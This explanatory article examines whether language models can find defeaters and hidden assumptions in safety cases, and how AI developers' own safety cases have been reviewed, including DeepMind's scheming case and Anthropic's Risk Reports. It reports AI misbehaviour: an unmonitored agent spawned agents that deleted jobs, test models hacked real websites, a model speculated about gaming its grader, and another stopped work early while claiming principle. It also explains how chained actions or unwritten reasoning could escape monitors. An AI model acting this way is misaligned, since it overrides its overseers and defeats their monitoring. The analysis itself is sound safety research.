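
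### The collider and the small drone

A common test case is the machine protection system of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. The system has to divert the beam safely when stray particles threaten to damage the machine. Its safety case, which anyone can download, has about 500 boxes, including 105 potential defeaters written by people.

One of its claims is that a part of the system will pass on the signal to dump the beam in less than 100 microseconds. The human-written defeaters for this claim include a damaged signal loop, a transmission that takes too long and a power failure in the controller. A researcher can hide these defeaters, show a model the claim and see how many the model reproduces.

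In *CoDefeater* (2024), Gohar and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025) summarizes the main results. The model proposed defeaters for 58 propositions from the collider's case, and human assessors rated each result as a complete match, a partial match or no match with the original. More than half were complete matches.

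*CoDefeater* reports that the model had trouble with defeaters that depended on implicit assumptions, which matters more here than the defeaters it found. This may be because a claim's wording hints at some defeaters but not at assumptions the engineers never mentioned. For example, a claim about sending a signal within 100 microseconds suggests that the signal could be late or lost, so a model can find several defeaters by checking how each part of the sentence might fail.

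Gohar and colleagues also tried the method on claims about a small drone, including one about its battery, and found that the model could suggest plausible defeaters that nobody had foreseen. Comparing the model's suggestions with an existing list can't measure this ability. But an engineer still has to check whether a plausible suggestion applies to the drone.

GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and a current model would very probably match more of the list. It is harder to predict whether a current model would also close the gap on implicit assumptions, because even a model that reads the text better must still think of something outside the text.

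### GPT-4 Turbo and the trouble with similarity scores

Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2023) at York University in Toronto started by testing whether GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023, understood eliminative argumentation. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, they asked it 22 questions, such as what kinds of defeater there are. Two researchers marked the answers from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect), and the average was 1.40. This shows that the model knew the notation, but the test didn't require it to review a real case.

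The team's next experiment did use real cases. In *Using GPT-4 Turbo To Automatically Identify Defeaters In Assurance Cases*, Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues removed the defeaters from eight fragments of the collider's case and one from an air traffic control system's, then asked the model to supply its own. They tried four prompts, with or without a solved example and with or without background on the system. They used programs to measure how similar the model's text was to the original, and two people rated how reasonable the defeaters were.

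| Prompt | Similar spelling | Shared phrases | Shared vocabulary | Reasonableness (1 best, 5 worst) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No example, no background | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 4.72 |
| Example only | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 2.94 |
| Background only | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 4.00 |
| Example and background | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 3.89 |

The best prompt produced defeaters that the raters considered moderately reasonable. The first two rows show why the similarity scores are unreliable. Their scores for spelling and vocabulary are almost identical, yet the raters found the defeaters in the first row close to unreasonable.

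Background information made the defeaters less reasonable when the prompt also included an example. That is odd, because a human reviewer would want to know as much about the system as possible. The result may be chance, since there were only nine fragments. Or a 2023 model may have followed the task less closely in a longer prompt, in which case the finding wouldn't apply to current models.

A more lasting problem is that a model could reproduce nearly all of the reference list without finding a hidden assumption. The list contains 20 defeaters, two of them with identical wording. Sixteen are rebutting, two are undermining and two are undercutting. One of the undercutting defeaters is that communication between subsystems fails, which is a fault in the machine and not obviously a gap in the reasoning.

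### Engineers working with a model's defeaters

The experiments above compare a model's defeaters with a list. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) describes a project that also studied what engineers did with a model's defeaters.

GPT-4 first generated 171 defeaters for fragments of two cases, the collider's and one for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. Each had to state what the flaw was, where in the case it occurred and why it mattered. One was that the case depended on a radar system whose inner workings nobody had analysed, so engineers couldn't predict its failures. Reviewers gave it full marks for "why" but none for "where", because it named no specific claim.

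About 52% of the defeaters were concrete on all three points. About 5% were beyond repair, meaning irrelevant or incoherent, and the rest were usable but vague in some respect. Viger's example of a useless defeater is that some unconsidered factor might undermine some claim. A useful one is that the tests behind a particular claim never check how the cruise control handles wrong sensor readings, which exposes the hidden assumption that the readings are correct.

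Eight practitioners then used the system while working on safety cases. They added about 32% of the model's defeaters to their cases and found them most useful as a check after their own first attempt. About 23% of the defeaters came only from the practitioners and about 30% only from the model. If these are shares of everything found, the practitioners working alone would have missed nearly a third of the defeaters.

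This is the best evidence so far that a model's objections can add something to an expert's, but it comes from eight people. Adding a defeater to a safety case takes little effort, and it doesn't show that the engineer then changed the design or found the system less safe than it seemed. The published percentages also combine all kinds of defeater, so the share that concerned unstated premises is unclear.

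A small trial by Robin Bloomfield, a British specialist in safety cases, was less encouraging. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (2025), he had ChatGPT and Gemini extract the claims from the report of HARDENS, a project on digital safety systems for nuclear reactors, and then list defeaters. The two lists shared many core risks, such as unsound software tools and incomplete requirements, but each had items that the other lacked. These included doubts about the logic of the safety case itself, which Gemini listed, and the risk that using verification tools could give engineers false confidence, which ChatGPT listed.

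Neither model found the defeater that Bloomfield considered most important, the drone's battery problem, but they did find the general class it belongs to, which is that the tests may not resemble real use. How much this helps could depend on the reviewer. An expert who reads it might think of old batteries, while a busy manager might agree that tests are never perfect and move on.

Bloomfield also tried using capture-recapture to estimate the total number of defeaters from the overlap between the two lists. He estimated a total of about 70 from the roughly 40 defeaters listed, and about 30 important ones from a narrower list of 20. He regards these estimates as only a hint of what the method could do, partly because the two models learned from similar data.

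### Models as reviewers of whole cases

Most of these experiments used fragments of a safety case. Yu and colleagues gave models four complete cases, which were small by industrial standards, at 24 to 76 boxes each. They came from a set that included cases for a medical infusion pump, software for an instant messaging server and the part of a self-driving system that predicts how other road users will move.

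Four models reviewed them: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each review applied one of four criteria from the GSN standard, which become harder in this order:

1. **Comprehension.** Can the reviewer trace each claim to its evidence?
2. **Form.** Does the diagram follow the rules, with no circular arguments or unsupported claims?
3. **Clarity.** Does the case give readers enough information to interpret it correctly?
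4. **Criticism.** Do the premises justify the conclusion, and what would defeat it?

The researchers used three prompts and ran everything five times, producing 960 reviews. The plain prompt only described the criterion. The second added step-by-step instructions, and the third also included an example of a human review.

Every model's average rating of the cases fell between 2.5 and 3.75 on a scale from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). But the models' agreement on individual ratings was close to chance, with a Fleiss' kappa between −0.16 and 0.15. Low agreement would be natural if the four cases were about equally good, but it also means that a model's overall grade is a poor guide to which case needs more work.

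One of the researchers then rated the reviews, again with 1 as the best score. On the criticism criterion, which covers hidden assumptions, DeepSeek-R1 with the fullest prompt scored 1.1 for how concretely it explained its points but 3.0 for how useful they were. The other models showed a similar gap. A review could identify the exact box, describe a problem in detail and propose a remedy without helping the engineers.

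The safety case for the infusion pump includes an unsupported claim that the designers have dealt with the risk of an overdose. DeepSeek-R1 spotted this gap and suggested test results and hazard analyses that could fill it. Gemini spotted it too, but wrongly reported that the claim about underdoses also lacked support, apparently because both claims had the label G3.

All four models missed some unsupported goals and some duplicate labels. A simple program could find these gaps by checking the diagram, and newer models would probably miss fewer of them. Finding the premise that a strategy leaves out is harder, and this experiment didn't measure it, because no answer key existed for the four cases. The experiment also didn't include sound cases as controls.

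The models often flagged boxes that referred to a document without explaining it. The engineers had that document but the models didn't, and a better model would have the same problem. In a real review, a model that sees only the diagram can't distinguish an assumption that is missing from the case from one stated in the 400 documents behind it. Human reviewers have a milder version of this problem, since authors often assume that reviewers know the system as well as they do.

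Converting a safety case into a format that software can check can introduce errors. Bloomfield had Gemini translate 285 claims from real safety cases into a simple logical form, and the translation lost or changed the meaning of 36 of them, or 13%. In one, "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" became "complexities". Dropping a qualifier can hide a condition that the engineers stated from the reviewer.

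### Scoring defeaters automatically

Judging defeaters by hand is slow, and experts disagree about them. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, posted online in July 2026, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner tried to automate the judging, using the GPT-4 defeaters from the collider and cruise control cases.

Two experts marked the "what", "where" and "why" of each defeater as 0 (missing or unacceptable), 1 (generic) or 2 (specific and reasonable). Their agreement was at best moderate. For the "why" of the cruise control defeaters, they gave the same mark 56% of the time. Both mostly gave 2s, so they would have agreed about that often by chance.

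The automatic method works as follows:

1. BERT, which dates from 2018, converts the text of each defeater into a list of 768 numbers that represent its meaning.
2. A program measures how close these numbers are to those for the claim under attack and for the rest of the case.
3. A classifier learns to predict the experts' marks for "what" and "why" from these measurements. It trains mostly on the 70 or so defeaters on which the experts agreed.
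4. The researchers test the classifier on 92 other defeaters, on which the experts mostly disagreed about at least one part.

The classifier's F1 score averaged 0.84 over both cases, but this score seems to count a prediction as right if it matches either expert. The paper reports that the classifier was right on 92% of the cruise control "whys" in the test set, yet the experts gave the same mark for only about a quarter of them, so no program could have matched both experts that often. Against each expert separately, the classifier scored between 0.43 and 0.69.

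Matching at least one of two experts is easy when they disagree, because if one gives a 1 and the other a 2, either mark counts as correct. Based on the published marks, a program that gave full marks to every "what" and "why" in the test set would match at least one expert about 93% of the time. The classifier nearly did this, giving full marks to 169 of 184.

Rohlinger and colleagues also report that the classifier agreed with each expert more closely than the experts agreed with each other. That comparison is unfair to the experts, because the researchers chose the test set for the experts' disagreements. Even on this set, the classifier's agreement with individual experts on "what" and "why" ranged from slightly below chance to a kappa of 0.34.

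Even if a better method matched a real expert consensus perfectly, it would measure only what the experts marked, which is whether a defeater is specific and reasonable on its face. In the drone case, the objection "The charge sensor freezes below −10°C, so the drone won't detect a low battery and Goal 2 fails" has a clear what, where and why. It would probably get full marks from a reader who didn't know that this sensor works down to −30°C. The question "Who checks that the landing sites are empty?" would score lower because it names no goal, although it exposes the assumption that matters most.

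A consensus also covers only the defeaters on the list, so it can't show whether GPT-4 missed an assumption altogether. The defeaters on which two experts agree are likely to be the easier ones, so a classifier trained on them learns less about the harder cases, where engineers most need help. A scorer that distinguished vague defeaters from good ones more reliably than this one does could still save time by removing the vague ones before an engineer reads the list.

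### The critique from NASA

Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman, researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center, surveyed the work on language models and safety cases in early 2025. They found 14 publications, six of which proposed using models to generate defeaters. Eight of the 14 tested whether their proposal worked. They concluded that none had shown that its proposal worked, and that there were good reasons to think the proposed uses might make systems less safe or fail to save money.

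**Matching a human list of defeaters does not show that a safety case is sounder.** Most of the tests checked whether a model could do well on quizzes or reproduce what people had written. Graydon and Lehman point out that the models may have seen the examples in training, since the papers containing them came out before the models' knowledge cutoffs. The examples were small and academic, and left out much of what real certification requires. A human list is also a doubtful standard. Graydon and Lehman asked what the right number of defeaters was after some researchers complained that a model hadn't produced it.

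The researchers have partial answers. Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues accept that GPT-4 Turbo's training data may have included their material, but argue that it didn't include the fragments in the new format they used. This argument is weak, because reformatting a claim about a beam signal doesn't change what the claim is about. Yu and colleagues included a recent case to reduce the risk, but admit that this doesn't remove it. The user study that Viger describes is a better answer, because the practitioners judged whether they wanted each defeater in their case. But fully answering the critique would also require evidence that the finished case, or the system, is better.

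Some published defeaters are ways in which equipment can fail, such as a loss of power, rather than flaws in reasoning. Engineers already look for these failures in a hazard analysis, a systematic search for what could go wrong, long before they finish the safety case. Graydon and Lehman ask whether searching for defeaters adds to that analysis or replaces it, and whether it is as effective as whatever it replaces.

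This objection is largely right about the experiments, as the collider's reference list shows. But people wrote that list, so the confusion didn't begin with language models. Rohlinger and colleagues report the point without disputing it. The three-part marking scheme doesn't resolve it either, since "the controller loses power, which would stop the signal in claim 30" has a what, a where and a why.

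The distinction isn't absolute, however. A power failure points to a hidden assumption if the case depends on a steady supply that nobody has examined. A fairer test would check whether the engineers already knew about a problem, by giving the model the finished hazard analysis along with the safety case and counting only the defeaters that are new. It should also include human reviewers using a checklist, which Graydon and Lehman suggest as a cheaper alternative. If models have learned common patterns of defeaters, the checklist could list those patterns. The studies in their survey compared models with human lists or with other models and prompts, so they can't show whether a checklist would do as well.

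Everyone in this debate agrees that a person has to check the model's output. Graydon and Lehman argue that checking defeaters is a different task from thinking them up, and that nobody knows how well people do the checking. They consider the thinking the hard part of a safety case, and say that a tool that writes the text may tempt engineers to skip the thinking.

The strongest counter-argument, from Viger, is that a false defeater, which creates needless doubt, does less harm than a false assurance. If an engineer asks a model whether a car's automatic brakes are safe at night and the model wrongly replies that infrared sensors make them safe, the mistake creates false confidence. If the model raises a false defeater, the engineer wastes some time on a problem that doesn't exist, but the car is no less safe. The project therefore presents defeaters as questions to review and intends them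 to support the engineers' own search, not replace it.

That works for the defeaters a model gets wrong but not for the ones it leaves out. An engineer who has worked through 40 objections from a model may well feel that the case has survived a thorough review, even if the model never mentioned the people on the landing site. Rejecting false doubts also takes time. The practitioners in the user study rejected about two-thirds of the model's defeaters, and they could have spent that time looking for others.

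Bloomfield, who is more hopeful about the technology than Graydon and Lehman, noticed some of these effects while using it. He found that searching for defeaters in dialogue with the tool built understanding, but he also found it "somewhat addictive" and warns that it can displace real thinking and obscure the important issues. He says that some of the effort people put into safety cases has no benefit and can be automated, but that in other cases the struggle is how people come to understand the system, so a tool that does the work for them deprives them of that understanding. In the experiment described earlier, expert analysts mostly followed an AI agent's preferences, which suggests that this worry is realistic.

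Graydon and Lehman go further and describe everything language models write as bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, speech produced without regard for the truth. This is a good reason not to rely on a model's assurance that a system is safe, but engineers can still use its objections because they can check them independently, for example by testing whether old batteries run down faster. The criticism is also dated, because models have become much better at judging arguments since the survey.

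When engineers see the model's defeaters may matter more than which model they use. The practitioners found the defeaters most useful after a first pass of their own. This order keeps engineers thinking for themselves and limits the harm from trusting the model's list. To test it, researchers could remove several important premises from a long, unpublished safety case and give the case to three groups of engineers. The first group would see the model's defeaters at the start, the second would see them only after writing its own, and the third would get a checklist instead. The researchers would count how many missing premises each group found and record whether it then refused to approve the system.

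## Reviewing the safety cases of AI developers

AI companies now write safety cases, or looser documents that serve the same purpose, for their own models. Many of them use an inability argument, the claim that a system is safe because it isn't capable of causing the harm. The company then doesn't have to prove that the model has good intentions, but must make assumptions about what causing the harm would require. Outside experts have reviewed some of these documents, and Anthropic has published reviews by its own models. The human reviews are the closest thing to a standard for judging the models' reviews.

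### DeepMind's scheming case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The main argument is short:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need two abilities. One is stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. The other is situational awareness, which is knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is in a test.
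2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. Therefore, Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to attack the premises or the definitions. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, did both. Six people worked on the review for about one day a week over three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The review had seven steps:

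1. The team studied safety-case methods.
2. Each member read the case alone and wrote down doubts.
3. The team examined what the case covered, which decision it supported and whether its steps followed.
4. They drew a model of the whole system in use, including the software and people around Gemini.
5. They brainstormed routes to severe harm and worked out four of them in detail.
6. They weighed the test results, read the literature that DeepMind cited and searched for counter-examples.
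7. They wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against load-bearing parts of the original.

### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

One of the team's findings concerns the premise about stealth, which DeepMind supports by comparing the model to an employee. DeepMind argues that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their company, so a model under similar oversight would need the same skill. The diagram of the case presents this as a claim that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, and labels the evidence "threat modelling and examples". The team found only a short paragraph of assertion, with no formal threat model or worked example.

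They then looked for people who had caused great damage under ordinary oversight, and found two clear cases. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In each case, one bad change passed through a privileged channel and the ordinary controls failed to stop it, without anyone having to hide anything.

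The safety case leaves unstated the assumption that no single approved change can do severe damage. The negation test shows why this assumption matters. If a single approved change can cause severe harm, a model that is bad at stealth could cause it too, so poor results on stealth tests would not show that the model is safe. The assumption is only partly hidden, because the diagram states the broader claim about people.

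CrowdStrike is the stronger of the two examples. DeepMind's case doesn't define severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. Knight Capital lost less than half of $1 billion. CrowdStrike's losses meet the threshold, but another DeepMind paper described severe harm as incidents that "significantly harm humanity", and DeepMind might not count a computer outage as one.

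Both incidents were also accidents. A defender of the case could reply that a model planning sabotage would have to reason about it, and that monitors could catch the reasoning. That might save the conclusion, but safety would then depend on good monitoring rather than on the model's inability. Engineers call this a control argument, and it needs different evidence. The reviewers call the premise "not established" and don't argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

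### First readings and structured review

The team's notes allow a rough comparison between simply reading a safety case and analysing it step by step. After the first reading, the readers' combined doubts covered many of the points that the structured review later developed, and all the readers could see that the case was incomplete. Readers with more experience of AI and safety engineering found more problems.

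At the end of the project, the reviewers went back to the first list and found four significant points that six weeks of structured work had not developed:

- The case considers whether Gemini can scheme, but not how inclined it is to do so.
- It treats the ability to scheme as all or nothing, when a model might have it in part.
- A model doesn't need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively.
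- The case mixes an inability argument with a control argument.

The point about monitoring is close to the objection from CrowdStrike. A reader had this suspicion on first reading, and the search for counter-examples produced evidence for a version of it.

Structured work also produced findings that a quick reading would probably miss. The reviewers' model of the system has 11 components, including memory, tools, safety monitors and the people who approve the work. DeepMind had tested only the language model, so its case assumes that the surrounding software doesn't supply abilities the model lacks. But instructions and memory can give a model a lot of information about its situation, and the software that runs it can chain together many harmless-looking actions so that no single step triggers a monitor. When the reviewers checked DeepMind's sources on situational awareness, they found support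 only for the weaker claim that such awareness comes in degrees and is relevant to safety.

They also considered how long the case would stay valid. DeepMind expected it to hold for the model's immediate successors over about four months. A safety case of this kind assumes that the model lacks some abilities, but during those months DeepMind would be working to add them by improving planning and awareness of context, which customers want.

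Two reviewers rated how strongly each test result supported each claim. They found that doing so made them think harder about the evidence, but that the ratings were not directly useful.

This was not a controlled comparison. The same people did both kinds of review, and they had studied the method the week before their first reading. They published no count of what each stage found. They also assessed the value of their own work, and nobody knows what all six missed. Their standard may have been too strict, because they judged the case as support for a decision to deploy Gemini although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it that way or published it only as research.

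Even so, judging from the notes, a language model might help early in a review. A model that reads a case once and lists doubts about it does roughly what each reviewer did in the first week. The reviewers spent most of the four person-months turning such doubts into evidence, which is harder to automate with a single prompt.

### A sound conclusion from a weak argument

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines a less formal document. Anthropic expects to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The first, in February 2026, concluded that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. In outline, the argument was:

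1. Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, even after three months of modest improvements to the software around it.
2. So it is not close to fully automating AI research.
3. AI research is an "early proxy" for research in other dangerous fields.
4. So the risk from automated research in any field is very low.

METR, which measures AI time horizons, found two gaps. One is that Anthropic gives no argument for its claim that the ability to do AI research is an early proxy for other dangerous capabilities. A model might, for instance, become dangerous in biology before it can do an AI researcher's job. METR thinks the claim is probably right but wants evidence that compares the fields.

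The other gap is the report's unstated assumption that only full automation is dangerous. Suppose AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results, while people chose only the overall direction. AI research would not be fully automated, but it could still speed up enough to create the risks the report describes.

The evidence for the first step was also weak. It came mainly from a survey of 16 staff, in which the lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Everyone could have given that answer while believing the chance was 40%, which is not very low. The survey's introduction said it would help to rule a risk level in or out, and a table label referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". Five people at first chose a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. One of the five never directly answered the question, but the report counted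 that person as a no. METR objected to the miscount in its original review and expected Anthropic to correct it.

METR nevertheless agreed with the report's conclusion. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, and the public had used the model for months without any credible account of it doing so in a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report.

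A reviewer has to judge whether the argument holds separately from whether its conclusion is true. In the tests of planted flaws, both models and people did much worse when faulty reasoning led to the right verdict. A model that starts by considering whether Opus 4.6 is dangerous could correctly decide that it isn't and never notice that the argument about an early proxy is missing. That argument will matter again when Anthropic uses the same reasoning for a stronger model.

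### What the February report didn't consider

The February report made another hidden assumption in its sections on chemical and biological weapons, which METR did not review. Anthropic uses filters called classifiers to stop its models from giving dangerous biological help. These protect the public only if the relevant conversations pass through them. The report assumed they did, but for eleven months many did not.

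The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) covers a disclosure in Anthropic's next Risk Report, on 14 August. From May 2025 to April 2026, the bioweapon classifiers did not run on the platforms where Anthropic pays contractors to talk to its models and rate the answers. Roughly 50,000 people had about 133 million exchanges on these platforms during that period. A software setting meant only for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many vendors had no screening that could stop even an unsophisticated attacker.

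Anthropic wrote that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It changed its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low.

It seems to have caused no harm. A Claude model searched all the contractors' messages and marked 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. But Anthropic also concluded that other undiscovered gaps of this kind were now more likely.

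In February, an outside reviewer could have noticed that the argument depends on every route to the models having a filter, and asked for a list of routes. Only someone with access to Anthropic's systems could have found the setting that turned the filters off. Similarly, in Bloomfield's drone trial, the models named the general class of problem but not the problem itself. A general question is still worth raising if someone at the company then has to answer it in detail.

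Another incident in the August report shows a similar gap. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an employee working outside the usual logging gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People discovered the agents through the deleted jobs rather than through monitoring. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this. A safety argument that relies on monitoring assumes that the monitoring covers every agent, which was not true in this case.

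### Probabilities from fifty copies of a model

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes an early attempt to use language models in AI safety cases, in which the models estimated how likely known doubts were to be true. The study used a published template for arguing that an AI system cannot help cyberattackers.

They first showed how strict notation can expose an assumption. In one part of their example, the developer claims that it can detect a new type of attack and take its AI offline within seven days. Three smaller claims support this, each giving a time limit for one stage. The limits total seven days, so the developer's claim holds only if each stage starts as soon as the previous one ends. Under the notation, the author must state this assumption as a separate claim, and a reader can then ask whether a company would switch off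 its product without delay.

To quantify such doubts, the researchers adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. They replaced the experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini and gave them 40 different roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The process stopped when the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure gave more weight to copies whose answers changed least between rounds.

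The table shows the estimated probability that each doubt about the template would stand.

| Doubt | Probability |
|---|---|
| Attackers' own data undermines the evaluation | 73% |
| Cyber risks may grow faster than monitoring can follow | 71% |
| Serious attacks may stay undisclosed | 69% |
| Combined test scores miss real capabilities | 68% |
| Developers have reasons not to shut a model down | 67% |
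| Evaluators under pressure may bias the tasks | 66% |
| Developers can't see all the ways others enhance the model | 62% |
| Models scheme and get around fine-tuning | 19% |

These probabilities are repeatable, with standard deviations of four to seven points over ten runs, but not very informative. The first seven doubts are within 11 points of each other, so a single run could easily put them in a different order. The researchers wanted the probabilities to help them decide which doubts to tackle first, but figures this close together are little help.

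The researchers had checked the method on 100 Metaculus forecasting questions with known answers and found it better calibrated than the site's human forecasters. Calibration means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. If 40% of the questions resolve as yes, a forecaster who always answers 40% is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which questions are more likely to resolve as yes. The doubts about the safety case have no known answers, so the check doesn't show whether 67% is a reasonable figure for developers' reluctance to shut down a model.

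The 50 copies are also likely to share the same mistakes, even in different roles, so they don't provide 50 independent opinions. The panel rated only one doubt unlikely, and it concerns scheming by AI models. That rating may well have been right for the models of early 2025, but agreement among copies of one model is weak evidence for it.

If the conclusion of a safety case needs seven independent claims, each with probability p, the conclusion has probability p⁷. For 95% confidence in the conclusion, each claim needs about 99.3%. The calculation leaves out any necessary eighth claim that the safety case doesn't state, so a precise total can hide the missing claim that a reviewer should look for. Barrett, Fox and colleagues found such probabilities hard to justify but thought that producing them could improve a safety case.

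### Anthropic's models review its reports

Anthropic has since used far more capable models for a task closer to review. When it releases a model, it publishes a system card, a long report on the model's tests. In April 2026, it asked Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model it had decided not to release to the public, to review the alignment section of the system card for Claude Opus 4.7. That section covers whether the model behaves as its developers intend.

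*Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* (2026) quotes much of the exchange. Mythos Preview had a near-final draft and access to relevant discussions on the company's internal Slack. It was prompted to compare the two and look for material misrepresentations, missing concerns or other important failings in the draft.

The model wrote that the section was a fair summary and confirmed that the draft disclosed the three issues that had worried staff most. But it found some summary points "milder" than the detailed sections behind them. It also noted that staff had written the assessment under time pressure and would have liked longer to explain why Opus 4.7 became more deceptive when researchers suppressed its internal representation of being tested. It added that there was less evidence from use inside the company than for some earlier models. According to an account on allthings.how, Anthropic broadly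 agreed.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated 28 May, includes the full prompt for the next such review. Mythos Preview could read many internal Slack channels, including most of the discussion of the assessment, and could send other AI agents to check particular points. Anthropic also told it not to read about earlier reviews because, without that instruction, it had found its own review of Opus 4.7 and written a very similar one instead of starting from scratch.

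This review found no false statements and no omissions in bad faith, but raised three points:

- **Missing test.** During training, Opus 4.8 sometimes speculated about how to satisfy whatever was grading it, in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. The draft concluded that this had not affected the model's outward behaviour. Mythos Preview pointed out that no evaluation specifically tested for behaviour aimed at gaming the training.
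- **Missing link.** Opus 4.8 had a habit of stopping work early and presenting this as a matter of principle. Evidence about the habit appeared in two separate sections, and the draft could have connected them more clearly.
- **Unconfirmed check.** One claim about transcripts from late in training might not apply to the version that Anthropic was about to release.

The point about the missing test is a good example of a hidden assumption. "We saw no bad behaviour" supports "there was no effect" only if the tests would have revealed an effect. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements. The objection about the release version also exposes the assumption that the transcripts match the released model, which should be simple to check.

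In August, Anthropic asked a newer model, Mythos 5, to review a section of its Risk Report. The Next Web reports that the model could read Slack, internal documents and the company's code, and that the review took 24 minutes. Anthropic asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or concealed too much of what the company knew. Mythos 5 described the section as candid and largely faithful, but made three criticisms. The first was that part of the section was more reassuring than the full record justified. The second was that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, letting in some test material. The third was that Anthropic had entirely removed an incident that the model described as among the most informative about alignment, when it could have removed only the sensitive details. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the section without fully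 addressing them.

The review also revealed that senior staff had disagreed about raising the official estimate of misalignment risk. An outside reader of the finished report would not have known how contested that decision was. A later system card from Anthropic says the estimate rose from very low to low because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

### What the models were asked to check

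These reviews mostly compare a report with the company's internal records, which is a narrower task than looking for hidden assumptions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* (2026), notes that Anthropic asked whether the section accurately summarised its investigations, not whether the investigations had reached the right answer. If everyone at the company shares an assumption, a report can reflect their discussions accurately and still be wrong. For example, if nobody had discussed the human feedback platforms before the February report, a model comparing the report with Slack would have found nothing missing.

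Human readers of the same documents have focused more on the argument. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz objects to the claim that Anthropic's threat modelling is sufficient. The August report lists eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe and argues that each is unlikely. But a company that prepares for eight chosen dangers learns little about how it would cope with one it did not list. Mowshowitz also doubts the assurance that monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour. In one set of Anthropic's tests, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back.

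The human and model reviews do overlap. Mowshowitz's review and Mythos 5's both raised the concern that Anthropic knows what its alignment tests will measure and may have trained its models in ways that make the results look better.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* looks for implicit assumptions in the card that Mythos Preview had reviewed. It argues that monitoring a model's written reasoning misses any reasoning the model doesn't write down, and that Anthropic underestimates how often models recognise a test. It also notes that most of the evaluators are Claude models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Mythos Preview was one of these Claude evaluators. Its published review praised the draft for acknowledging that awareness of tests could distort the results, but didn't mention the reliance on Claude evaluators.

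That omission proves little, because the published review was a short summary and Anthropic had not asked for a critique of its methods. The human author also had an advantage, since the card they were criticising already included the model's review.

### Conflicts of interest

Developers want their safety cases to succeed. Barrett, Fox and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and suggest an adversarial process like a court's, in which the developer argues for safety as well as it can and someone else explicitly aims to find flaws. A language model could take the second role, but Anthropic's prompts asked for a fair assessment rather than an adversarial one.

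A developer has several ways to influence a review, and it has some of them with human reviewers too:

| Document under review | Reviewer | Access | Developer's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's scheming case | Six outsiders | Mostly published documents | Could comment on a draft |
| Anthropic's section on automated research | METR | Some non-public evidence and correspondence with staff | Could veto publication |
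| Opus 4.8 alignment section | Mythos Preview | Internal Slack discussions | Trained the reviewer, wrote the prompt and controlled publication |
| August Risk Report | Mythos 5 | Slack, internal documents and code | Trained the reviewer, set the task and controlled publication |

METR's review ran from 6 March to 27 April. Anthropic removed nothing and did not use its veto. METR wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive information. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can also request an outside review of the August report, but according to Mowshowitz it had not done so.

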